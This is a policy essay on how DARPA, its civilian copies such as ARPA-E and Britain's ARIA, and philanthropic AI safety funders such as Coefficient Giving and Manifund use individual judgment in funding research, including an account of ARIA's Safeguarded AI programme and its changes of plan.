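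The results for DARPA's biggest recipients are harder to explain by PMs' use of private information. Among the top twenty recipients, linked organisations received about 19 to 25 percent more money than unlinked ones. Linked organisations outside the top twenty did not receive significantly more money, yet they had a larger advantage in patents, about 14 to 18 percent compared with 4 to 7 percent for those in the top twenty. If PMs were using what they knew to fund the most patents, the extra money should have gone to the smaller recipients. PMs might still have used private information to decide whom to fund, and other considerations to decide how much.

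Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran a placebo test on organisations that were already working under an unlinked PM when one of their former employees started managing another of their projects. If linked organisations were simply good at inventing, they should have done well on the older project too, but the researchers found no significant advantage there. They take this as support for the private-information explanation. But for patents relevant to the project, the estimated advantage was about half as large as under a linked PM, and its standard error was about as large as the estimate, so the test is too imprecise to show that the advantage disappears.

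### Whether patents can rule out favouritism

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that PMs' information outweighs any favouritism, because linked organisations do better. This is reasonable evidence that PMs don't give money to incompetent friends, but much weaker evidence that they don't favour a competent friend over a more competent stranger.

If a PM's former employer has five excellent teams and one poor one, and the PM funds all six, they may still do better on average than the funded teams with no link to the PM, even though the poor team's grant was a favour. To detect the favour, someone would have to compare the weakest of the six with the best team the PM rejected, but nobody knows how the rejected teams would have done, as is also the case at ARPA-E.

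Extra money may also produce extra patents. Linked organisations received about 27 percent more per project than unlinked ones with similar records, and on the three-year measure they applied for 9 to 17 percent more patents. Large organisations file most of their patents on work that DARPA doesn't fund, so we can't calculate a return per dollar from these figures. But they make it hard to argue from the patents alone that the extra money was well spent. PMs may also give more time and advice to people they know, in which case the results would partly reflect that attention.

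Patents are an odd measure for a military agency because some of its best results may be secret. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also looked at later defense contracts. After controlling for past contracts, they found that linked organisations generally won more contracts, but the total value was not significantly higher. Winning later contracts might mean that the technology was useful, or that the organisation has friends in the Department of Defense, which the test was meant to rule out.

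### Who checks a PM

If results can't rule out favouritism, funders have to rely more on other safeguards. Azoulay and colleagues describe a tension between autonomy and accountability in the ARPA model. Staff with fewer checks on them are less accountable for bad decisions. Program directors at ARPA-E stay for about three years, and a program's failure doesn't necessarily affect their next job. This may shield a PM from the consequences of carelessness as well as those of honest failure.

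Conflict-of-interest rules deal with the most obvious cases. They matter at DARPA because some PMs are on loan from universities that may seek DARPA funding. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, or those of an organisation that employs them or is discussing a job with them. Ethics rules also generally keep them out of decisions about an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency gives permission. However, most professional friendships last much longer than a year. The rules also make Ebrahimi and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because their data don't record whether a linked PM stepped aside and let someone else choose.

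The director's approval is a broader check. A director can ask why a PM chose particular teams and whether the reasons make sense, without knowing which technology will win. One PM told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to fund six teams because the work was so risky. If he had funded only four and they all failed, he said, he might have left out the two that would have worked. The director could assess that argument fairly easily. It would be much harder to notice if the PM had picked one of the teams because he liked its leader. Smaller awards may get less attention, since Ebrahimi and colleagues say that PMs face little or no oversight on awards of around half a million dollars. A director who re-examined every choice would take away the discretion that PMs are supposed to have, and Azoulay and colleagues say the ARPA model can't survive that kind of micromanagement.

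Reputation gives PMs a reason to behave well even when the director isn't watching. Those who impress the technical community can go on to senior jobs, as Arati Prabhakar did when she rose from PM to director of DARPA. Researchers also have to trust a PM with unpublished ideas, and may stop sharing them if the agency is careless. But many of the people who know a PM's work best are hoping for money from the program, so they have good reason not to complain. They may also be the PM's next employers, and a PM could earn their goodwill through good judgment or just by funding them generously.

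Congress controls the agency's budget and can act when something goes badly wrong, as it did when it closed John Poindexter's Information Awareness Office. But it is unlikely to notice that a PM has spent $40 million on a mediocre program run by old friends. Its main sanction also falls on the agency rather than the PM, who has often left by then.

### What a PM's results can show

Major successes are so rare that they are almost no use in holding a PM accountable, although achievements would be the usual way to judge someone with this much freedom. A former PM's impression popularized the rough figure of a 5 to 10 percent chance of a major success per program. If that figure is right, a PM who runs two programs has an 81 to 90 percent chance of having no major success (0.90² to 0.95²), assuming the results are independent.

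The two programs' outcomes probably aren't quite independent, because the same person chose both programs, often in the same field and on similar assumptions about where it was going. If the two always succeeded or failed together, the chance of neither succeeding would be 90 to 95 percent, the same as for an ARPA-E program director, who typically creates only one program.

A failure is therefore weak evidence about the person's ability. A director might think a new PM is equally likely to be ordinary, with a 5 percent chance of a major success per program, or twice as good, with a 10 percent chance. After two programs without a major success, the probability that the PM is the better kind should fall from 50 percent to 47 percent. At least one major success in those two programs would raise it to 66 percent, which is still far from proof.

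Successes are also misleading because some come from luck. If a hundred equally ordinary PMs each ran two programs, about ten of them would have a major success by luck. Those ten would give the interviews about how to run a program, though their habits might be no different from everyone else's.

A PM's chance of having no major success falls slowly as they run more programs. With eight programs, it would still be 43 to 66 percent. Even if each program had a 10 percent chance of major success, the PM would need to run 29 to bring the chance of having none below 5 percent, which would take about fifteen terms at two programs per term.

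An agency could count more modest successes instead. Richardson's team found a 67 percent rate of passing a useful product on. At that rate, a PM with two programs would have only an 11 percent chance of no success, so two failures would be a reason to ask questions. But a PM could improve that record by choosing safer work, as DARPA could improve its own.

### Judging the decision instead

Milestones give earlier and more frequent information than final results. *DARPA's Innovation Model* (Grayson, 2020), a set of slides by the then head of one of the agency's offices, lists metrics-based processes alongside staff autonomy. Fuchs describes a program on using light to carry data inside computer chips. It gave teams nine months to demonstrate working devices, followed by a two-year second phase with measurable targets every six months. A PM with several teams would soon have dozens of results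 to discuss with the director.

These results mainly show whether the teams are doing what the PM asked, not whether the PM asked for the right thing, and a PM who writes the milestones can make them easy. The results would reveal more about a PM's judgment if the PM also wrote down in advance how likely each team was to meet each target. Ten teams with four targets each would produce forty forecasts. Because the forecasts are related, they would provide less evidence than forty independent ones, but they could show fairly quickly that a PM was consistently too hopeful about one group of people.

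An agency can also review a PM's reasoning before the results arrive, so that the results can't sway the reviewer. The PM could record which alternatives they considered, why they preferred the chosen team and what would make them stop the project. But the reviewer may reward PMs who write persuasively, or insist on reasons that most experts would accept. That would bring back some of the caution that discretion is meant to avoid.

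The PM's process is easier to check without second-guessing the technical choice. Someone outside the program can ask whether the PM disclosed past ties, whether a person without those ties reviewed the linked proposals, and whether the PM talked to anyone outside their usual circle. In the silicon-germanium case, it would be a good sign if the PM had looked for other people working on the same effect instead of giving all the money to the first person who approached them. A good process doesn't guarantee a good program, but a PM can follow one even when the research fails.

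A PM's private information remains the hardest thing to check. A PM may be right that a former colleague is unusually good at rescuing failing experiments, but have no evidence except years of working in the same laboratory. A PM doing a favour could make the same claim. An agency with a hundred PMs could collect such claims and compare the results of teams with and without personal ties to their PM, preferably with records of the proposals it rejected. This might show whether such recommendations are usually worth following, but not whether a particular PM was being perceptive or just loyal.

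## Copies of DARPA, including those that fund AI safety research

Governments have copied DARPA several times since 2002, and these copies are the most direct evidence on premise 3, that the discretion DARPA gives its PMs also works elsewhere. Each agency adopted other parts of the ARPA model along with that discretion, so their results mainly test the easier reading of premise 3, in which discretion works well as part of a larger package.

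### The successor agencies

The US Department of Homeland Security launched HSARPA in 2002 to find technology that would fill gaps in the work of its border, Secret Service and Coast Guard staff. IARPA, which serves the intelligence agencies, grew out of a research office that the Central Intelligence Agency set up in 1998. In 2007 a committee of the National Academies, nongovernmental bodies of scientists that advise the US government, called for a DARPA-like agency for energy. Congress authorized ARPA-E that year and first funded it in 2009, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. In 2022 the US created ARPA-H for health research, and Britain created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

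| Agency | Independence | Staff discretion | Users of the results | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA | Sits inside the department's research directorate | Staff start from gaps in the department's operations | Border, Secret Service and Coast Guard staff | Little in public |
| IARPA | Answers to the head of US intelligence, not to the agencies it serves | PMs design and run programs for a fixed term | Intelligence agencies | Little in public, partly because the users work in secret |
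| ARPA-E | Director reports to the energy secretary | Program directors design programs, choose projects and manage them | Mostly private companies | Several studies, some with comparison groups |
| ARPA-H | Director reports to the health secretary | Close to DARPA's on paper | Patients, hospitals and companies | Too young to judge |
| ARIA | Public body at arm's length from ministers | Programme directors design, fund and redirect programs | No fixed customer | Mostly ARIA's own accounts |

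HSARPA and IARPA can be compared with DARPA on little more than their organisational structure. When Azoulay and colleagues surveyed the research in 2018, they knew of only one quantitative study that used an ARPA agency's internal records, which was about ARPA-E.

All the civilian copies differ from DARPA in who uses their results, as the column on users shows. DARPA's parent department buys aircraft, radios and software, so a PM with a good result knows which customers to approach, even if the armed services are slow to respond. The Department of Energy doesn't buy car batteries by the million. Azoulay and colleagues cite research by Sen (2017), who found that ARPA-like agencies see themselves both as "islands", separate from ordinary operations, and as "bridges" to industry. A law can make an agency separate by giving it its own director and hiring rules, but its connection to industry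 depends on customers it doesn't control.

### What evaluators found at ARPA-E

Congress asked the National Academies to review the agency. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that about half of the agency's projects had led to a publication and about 13 percent had obtained a patent. Roughly a quarter of the teams had attracted further funding, an early sign of commercial interest. The committee found no sign that ARPA-E was failing or needed reform, but thought it was too young, and its budget too small, to have transformed the energy system.

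These figures cover only ARPA-E, so they can't show whether another funder would have done as well. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) compares ARPA-E with other parts of the department, using nearly 4,000 awards made to outside organisations between 2009 and 2015 and the publications and patents that resulted. The odds of producing both a publication and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E's awards as for similar awards from elsewhere in the department. If 4 percent of ordinary awards produced both, for example, five times the odds would mean about 17 percent.

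The difference is large, but the measure suits ARPA-E unusually well. The department's other offices mostly specialise in either basic science or applied technology, whereas Congress asked ARPA-E to work across the two. An office that funds pure physics can succeed without its researchers filing patents. Still, ARPA-E's awards produced their extra inventions without producing fewer scientific papers, which might have been a worry with an agency that manages researchers so closely.

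*Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups Funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein et al., 2020) followed 25 young companies that won ARPA-E money in 2010. It compared them with companies that ARPA-E had rejected, companies funded by a related government scheme, and other clean-technology startups. ARPA-E's companies patented more than all three groups, and at about twice the rate of the other clean-technology startups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, judging by survival, venture capital, and sale or stock-market listing. But they had no statistically significant business advantage over other clean-technology startups.

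The rejected companies are the most interesting group, because studies of grant selection often leave out rejected applicants. But the comparison can't show whether ARPA-E's staff picked better companies or the money and attention improved average ones. Only the first would be evidence of good judgment about what to fund, though the second would still count in favour of the model as a whole. With 25 companies, a few lucky ones could also have a large effect on the result.

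Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers, so agreement between the studies is weaker confirmation than it would be if unconnected people had written them. Azoulay and colleagues disclose that two of them sat on the National Academies committee and that the other two, Goldstein and Kearney, were consultants to it. Goldstein also co-wrote both comparison studies and the research on how ARPA-E's directors used reviewers' scores. The overlap is natural, since few people have had access to the agency's files, and not all of the results are flattering.

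Azoulay and colleagues also noted in 2018 that nobody yet credited ARPA-E with a success on the scale of the internet or GPS. This is little evidence either way, because ARPA-E had run so few programs for so few years. ARPA-E gives premise 3 some support on its easier reading, because an agency outside defense adopted the model and had a good early output of inventions. None of the three evaluations tested what would have happened if a panel had chosen the projects while the agency kept its independence and active management.

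### ARIA's bet on programme directors

ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, relies on individuals even more openly than DARPA does. Gur (2026), its founding chief executive, recalls in *Stay bold, ARIA* that the agency began with an open call for programme directors. He was betting that talented people would lead it to bigger opportunities "than any strategic analysis could yield". For its first round of small "seed" grants, ARIA asked for three-page applications and promised decisions within three weeks, before it had systems to sign contracts or move money.

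A programme director does much the same job as a DARPA PM, usually for three years with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) traces the role to the ARPA model. Kathleen Fisher, who had created the HACMS program on hack-proof vehicles at DARPA, succeeded Gur in February 2026. When ARIA announced her appointment, it said it would rely on programme directors as before.

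ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is the closest thing to a direct test of the DARPA precedent in AI safety. ARIA follows the ARPA model, and the program's first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, designed the £59 million program around his own idea. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that an AI system is trustworthy.

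### How Safeguarded AI is supposed to work

The idea is to let an untrusted AI system do difficult work and have something much simpler check it. Suppose engineers want an AI system to help balance an electricity grid. They first need a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification of what the system must achieve or avoid. The specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the probability if the system did nothing.

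The AI then designs a controller for the grid, together with a *certificate*, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification when it operates in the modelled grid. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but a small, trusted program can check it with far less computation, so the engineers do not have to trust the AI.

They do have to trust the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way in which the grid can fail, the power may still go out even if the proof is correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in these assumptions as proofs grow larger. Part of the program therefore aims to help people write and examine the assumptions, including non-mathematicians who would have to live with the risks.

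This arrangement was called a "gatekeeper" in the original plan, published in early 2024. Dalrymple wanted to show that it could bring real economic benefits in areas where mistakes are dangerous. A successful demonstration might help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

The first of the program's three parts would develop the theory and the software. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams from universities in Britain, Italy and Estonia, and a few independent researchers, who might have struggled to win an ordinary university grant. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports that ARIA offered £14.2 million in early 2025 for the software and the tools for using it, and expected to fund three to six teams.

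For the second part, machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the program's money, to a single non-profit that would train AI systems to use the tools. ARIA first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

The third part would try the method on practical problems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one such project, which aimed to give numerical guarantees for AI systems that automate business processes. Another team worked on supply chains for medicines.

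### Changes of plan and leadership

Little of the plan outside the first part survived the next year unchanged.

| Date | Change | Reason that ARIA or its staff gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARIA cancels the machine-learning part and later puts its £18 million into the tools | General AI models would soon have most of the abilities it was meant to develop |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second round of practical projects and turns toward cybersecurity | AI had advanced faster than expected, and risky models had become openly available |
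| February 2026 | Fisher replaces Gur as chief executive | Gur's tenure ended |
| By April 2026 | Nora Ammann replaces Dalrymple, who stays as technical adviser | Dalrymple chose to change roles, after almost three years |
| May 2026 | Ammann publishes a new plan, and ARIA calls for cybersecurity proposals | International agreement on gatekeepers now looked less likely to come in time |
| September 2026 | ARIA opens a rolling call for more cybersecurity teams | To fund further teams in quarterly rounds |

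*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of the first of these decisions. Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Paying a special team to develop abilities that were coming anyway had lost so much value that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

Even so, he had not thought of stopping the competition, because applications were about to close. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They called Gur, who told them to go ahead.

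This is a good example of what the ARPA model can do. A research council that had already promised £18 million through a formal competition would have found it hard to withdraw, and might have spent the money on work that general-purpose models were about to make unnecessary. Later evidence on AI progress supports Dalrymple. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt 16,000 lines of biology software, which would have taken human engineers an estimated two to seventeen weeks. But writing software is easier than proving it correct, so the test doesn't settle whether ARIA could safely leave all the machine learning to others.

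But it's a weaker example of one person's discretion. Dalrymple judged the technology, but the boldest part of the decision came from his superior, the chief technology officer. Without that intervention, Dalrymple would apparently have read the applications and then rejected them all. DARPA's history has similar episodes, in which PMs later got credit that an office head or agency director deserved. In this case the leaders gave Dalrymple more freedom by telling him about an option he didn't know he had.

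The decision also hurt people outside ARIA. The teams that ARIA had paid to prepare proposals had spent months on a competition that no longer existed, and other possible applicants may have turned down different work to enter. If this happened often, good researchers would start waiting to see whether each of ARIA's plans lasted. When ARIA changed the third part, it limited the damage by letting existing projects run to their planned end and considering extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

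The change of director seems to have gone more smoothly than the change of plan. Ammann had worked on the program since before it began, and Dalrymple remained available to advise her. ARIA told the teams building the tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. This kind of handover may be a sensible way to avoid the loss of knowledge when a DARPA PM leaves. It also makes the program a poor test of whether a fixed term brings in fresh ideas, because the new director came from within the program.

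### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple's original plan for the program was about how the world should deploy powerful AI. By May 2026 the program had a different purpose under Ammann, whose plan is to make society more resilient by using AI to prove that important software and machinery work correctly. She argues that AI can now write software far faster than people can check it, while attackers are also gaining AI tools.

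The two purposes overlap. Better-protected power stations and water systems would be harder for a criminal using AI to attack, and perhaps also for an AI system acting on its own. But someone who joined the field to prevent AI systems from pursuing harmful goals might feel that the program had moved away from that work. Ammann's plan depends on other people succeeding at it, since her open questions include whether the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable" until 2030.

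A director who can change a program's goal can respond to events, but the agency loses a fixed standard for judging the director. Safeguarded AI has failed to bring about agreement on gatekeepers, which was its main aim in 2024, and has barely begun work on the main aim it has as of 2026. ARIA has been willing to publish its reasons for the change, so outsiders can at least see which aim they are judging the program by.

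The new focus closely resembles HACMS, which Ammann names as proof that the approach can work in principle. Dalrymple had already suggested a mathematically verified firewall to protect internet connections as a first demonstration. But the effort of proving software correct has tended to grow disproportionately with the software's size. ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of that work.

ARIA's 20 May call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), has two tracks. "Blue teams" build important software components with machine-checked proofs of their security, and a "red team" attacks those components. ARIA put £20 million into this effort, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from within the agency. Work proceeds in eight-week sprints. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that each blue team can receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million in the later rolling call.

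Eight weeks is a very short cycle for research. It suits a field where the tools may improve several times during one project, and it gives the director frequent chances to move money. It could also push teams toward parts of a problem that they can finish in two months.

### Results so far

Most of what Safeguarded AI has produced so far is preparatory work. The medicines team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified where the method might be most useful. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. In September 2026 ARIA listed many of the programme's theory projects as active and others as closed. The list doesn't show whether the closed projects were completed or ended early. When ARIA opened the rolling cybersecurity call that month, it had not yet announced the winners of the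 first call.

The program is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann says success by then would mean applying the method to important systems and producing an open-source toolkit that makes those applications possible. She expects the most important uses to come later, from people outside the program. That is a reasonable hope for a toolkit, but it means the main benefits would come after people decide whether to repeat the experiment.

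The red team offers the best chance of an early answer, as it did in HACMS. A useful result would also include the cost of the proofs, because after HACMS another secure component would add little unless AI had made the proofs much cheaper or allowed them to cover much larger systems.

None of this would show that a programme director chose better than a panel would have. Britain's ordinary research councils also fund mathematicians and computer scientists, but none of them received £59 million for the same purpose at the same time. For now, Safeguarded AI is evidence that a government can put one person in charge of a large AI safety program and change course quickly when that person's expectations prove wrong.

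ARIA's leadership has also faced a conflict of interest. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 after taking a job at the AI company Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had raised the matter the week before. She welcomed his decision but still wanted to see officials' assessments of the conflict, The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports. The government asked Clifford to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while it looked for a successor.

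Although a chair does not pick the teams in Safeguarded AI, the agency's leaders are the main check on its directors. The program's work matters commercially to AI companies, which Dalrymple expects to use its open-source tools to train their next models. An agency that gives its staff so much freedom needs leaders who can question decisions without conflicts of interest.

### Why AI Forge is a forum

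DARPA arranges some of its own research on trustworthy AI differently. In 2026 it announced AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government centre that works with companies on testing AI. The research is on understanding what AI systems are doing, controlling them and protecting them from attack. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, shared the launch letter with AI safety researchers as a way to get their kind of work into government and military use.

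DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and government bodies that will "identify, fund, and manage" the research, with a non-profit to administer it. The ARPA model gives almost exactly those three tasks to a PM, who could have run this as an ordinary program with a call for proposals and a dozen university teams. Individual DARPA staff may still have a good deal of influence inside the forum, but the formal responsibility belongs to a group.

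The agencies' stated reason is that neither universities nor companies can easily do this work alone. DARPA's *AI Forge* announcement, which NSF also published, says the research needs both "massive scale and deep, mission-driven work". Leading AI companies have the computers and the most capable models, while universities have researchers who can spend years on a question that won't lead to a product. DARPA (2026) therefore promises university researchers access to computing power and models at the scale the companies use.

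That explains why companies have to take part, but they should share in running it probably because a PM's usual tools work badly here. PMs persuade people by offering money, but $3 million, which is a lot for a university laboratory, is very little for a company that spends billions on computers. A company may also hesitate to open its models to outsiders who are looking for weaknesses. A seat in the forum gives it some say over the problems and early knowledge of the results. Three government bodies with different habits also have to agree, and NSF usually relies on review panels.

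Duration may also matter. DARPA wants AI Forge to create a "durable research ecosystem", whereas a PM's program normally ends after a few years and the PM leaves. AI Forge's individual projects will be much shorter than a PM's program. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultancy's summary, puts their likely size at $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to one year, with participants expected to share the intellectual property. HACMS, by comparison, ran long enough for its PMs to learn from one phase and change the next.

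The forum has its own risks, because companies will help choose research into the faults of their own products, and universities will help steer a fund they hope to get grants from. Such a group may settle on problems nobody objects to, when a good PM might have chosen one that makes a company uncomfortable. But a lone PM without access to the best models might study the wrong systems.

So DARPA, which has more experience with strong PMs than anyone, did not treat them as right for every kind of AI safety research. It is hard to infer much more from the choice until the forum has funded something. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website where universities apply to join, reported 129 participating institutions and no active projects, although the first round of applications had already closed.

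## The case AI safety funders make for individual judgment

DARPA put a forum in charge of AI Forge, but Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, has long argued for trusting individuals. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest based partly on best guesses, lists $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is more than the expected total for all the other funders on the list.

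Much of the case for individual judgment comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and left in 2024. He made the case in 2016 and 2017, when he and Cari Tuna still personally approved the grants.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky starts from *expected value*, the average result a decision would have if repeated many times. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. So a funder who cares only about expected value has no general reason to prefer either safe or risky grants. To favour risky grants, Karnofsky has to show that some do enormous good and that philanthropists are well placed to make them.

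His evidence for the enormous benefits comes from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a women's rights activist, paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. According to *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the introduction to an interview with Karnofsky, the researchers could not proceed without $40,000 from her. Either success could make up for a great many failures. Philanthropists can tolerate more failures than governments, which have to justify their spending to the public, or companies, which need a profit. Karnofsky calls this approach *hits-based giving*, by analogy with venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the money.

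Like DARPA's history, this one includes few failures. When Open Philanthropy studied philanthropy's past, it drew on a casebook of 100 of the highest-achieving foundation projects since 1900.

Karnofsky also expects the best risky grants to look bad to outsiders. Strong evidence takes time and money to produce, so it exists mainly for ideas that somebody has already funded. Ideas that most experts like can usually find money elsewhere. A new funder can therefore make the most difference with ideas that have little evidence behind them and that experts doubt. The reasons for backing such an idea may come from years of reading and conversation, which are hard to summarise in public. The people who understand the idea best may be the grantmaker's friends, because people who share an unusual interest tend to know one another. An outsider then sees a speculative grant to an acquaintance, recommended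 by other acquaintances.

Excellent proposals are usually strange, which is a good reason not to reject a grant just because it looks odd. But it is no reason to make the grant, since bad speculative proposals look odd too. If five out of a hundred strange proposals are excellent, the grantmaker still has to be able to tell those five from the rest.

Karnofsky accepts that the outsiders will sometimes be right. He wants grantmakers to know their field extremely well, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who have no ties to the applicant. He considers it a bad sign if no expert agrees with a grantmaker. These habits should prevent careless grants, but a grantmaker can follow all of them and still be wrong.

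He is also wary of large groups because he thinks that when many people with different views compromise, they usually reach a defensible decision but rarely an extraordinary one. That is plausible for a panel that averages its members' scores, but a funder can combine opinions in other ways.

### Projects, people and processes

*Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky 2017) describes three ways a donor with little time can delegate the work of choosing among hundreds of grants, using a proposed study of new malaria treatments as an example. In a *project-based* approach, a program officer finds the study and the donor decides whether it is likely to succeed. In a *people-based* approach, the donor trusts the program officer's opinion and pays for the study without knowing the details. In a *process-based* approach, reviewers rate the study against fixed criteria and a formula combines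 their ratings.

Karnofsky objects that in project-based giving, the donor decides while knowing less than anyone else involved. Program officers may respond by recommending grants that are easy to defend instead of the ones they think are best. When funders score applications against criteria, applicants learn to write whatever scores well, and unusual work may not fit the criteria.

He thinks people-based giving suits hits-based giving best, but he acknowledges problems with it. It depends on choosing the right people, and he knows no reliable way to judge someone except to work with them for a long time. The people chosen may favour their friends. A donor who looks for generally impressive people may also choose those already successful in popular fields, and so miss neglected fields.

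Open Philanthropy's answer was the "50/40/10 rule", which limited how much of a program officer's work its leaders had to take on trust. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* gives the formal terms as of March 2017. The last column applies them to a program officer with $20 million to give.

| Share of the program officer's grantmaking | What senior staff must think | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 percent | They understand the case for each grant and agree with it. | At least $10 million |
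| Up to another 40 percent | They could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. | Up to $8 million |
| Up to 10 percent | They need not see the case at all, but basic checks guard against risks to Open Philanthropy. | Up to $2 million |

If a program officer reasons well about the grants that leaders understand, the leaders have some grounds for trusting the rest. But the grants they understand aren't a random sample. The others are the hardest to explain, and someone can be careful with ordinary proposals and too hopeful about strange ones.

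Neither Karnofsky nor Toner says whether the shares refer to the number of grants or the amount of money. If a funder made nine grants of $1 million each and one of $11 million, the largest would be 10 percent of the grants but 55 percent of the money.

Karnofsky admits that his organisation's work tended to look project-based because its leaders asked so many questions. His ideal was to trust individuals almost fully, but the rule let a program officer act on only a tenth of the portfolio without the leaders' understanding.

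### How Coefficient Giving approves grants now

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* no longer mentions the 50/40/10 rule. Typically, a grantmaker talks to a possible recipient, writes a short note and asks senior colleagues whether to proceed. The grantmaker then investigates for one to three months, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and sends a longer case for the grant to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within two weeks.

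An outside body that holds the money, such as a foundation, carries out legal checks and gives formal approval. More than 99.5 percent of the grants approved by Coefficient's leaders have been funded, so in practice the leaders make the decision. The figure does not measure how often they reject a grantmaker's proposal.

Some senior program staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard process. Coefficient Giving does not say how large these pools are. Other grantmakers apparently cannot commit money on their own, but they still have a lot of influence. A member of one of the AI teams wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move over $100 million. "Moving" money here means finding and investigating grants that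 someone else approves.

The post's case for relying on individuals is more practical than Karnofsky's. There is money to give but few people who can judge where it should go, and if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars may go unspent for another year. A panel would make the shortage worse by occupying several of those people with every proposal. But the shortage also leaves each grantmaker's colleagues less time to question them.

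Grantmakers also have growing influence over the agenda. The donors and leaders choose broad areas, and the teams decide what those areas need. The recruitment post describes a shift toward finding a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the new project start. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertises for recruiters to help find these founders. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a member of Coefficient's technical team tells potential colleagues that if they want to prioritise a line of research, they have a good chance of making a lot of it happen.

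One team closed an open call for proposals to free up time for creating projects, because it had not received good applications to fill important gaps. The US Air Force got better results by inviting open proposals, though AI safety has far fewer established organisations that could send in ideas. Closing a call also makes a team less likely to hear about ideas it hasn't already thought of.

Coefficient Giving's choices also increasingly affect where other donors' money goes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

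### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund, an online funding platform founded in 2023, gives individuals more freedom with much less money. Its regrantors each receive a budget and choose grants themselves. By mid-2026, 22 of them had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, they made 146 grants worth about $2 million, an average of about $14,000 each.

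Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's "first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A researcher who isn't the better judge overall might still know of one excellent project that no foundation has noticed, while a professional with millions to spend has already funded the best ones they know. The argument therefore supports giving many people small budgets, but not giving anyone a large one, since a regrantor also runs out of excellent projects. Manifund does plan to give more money to regrantors whose grants turn out well.

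Manifund's main example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient, which Manifund calls Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund treats the original money as though it had bought shares. On that basis, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

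The increase comes mostly from one funder in the same community, whereas a rising share price would at least reflect what many investors were willing to pay. The $160 million is also mostly for future work. It would be a stronger sign of success if Timaeus's research had already made AI systems safer. The grant is also less of a test of separate judgments than it seems, because two of the regrantors added money relying on a third's endorsement, as Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* recounts.

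The benefit of individual judgment is clearer in a much smaller grant. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor, paid $7,200 so that Rob Long, instead of applying for jobs, could spend five weeks researching whether AI systems might be conscious. Long founded the research group Eleos AI a year later. He might have done so anyway, but it is easy to see how the money helped, and a foundation that took three months to investigate would have decided too late.

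Regrantors often agree with one another. In the 2025 cycle, seven of the eight best-funded projects received money from more than one regrantor. The exception, a group in Sydney, got $150,000 from Becker alone, but he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of it.

### Simulated delegation and a committee

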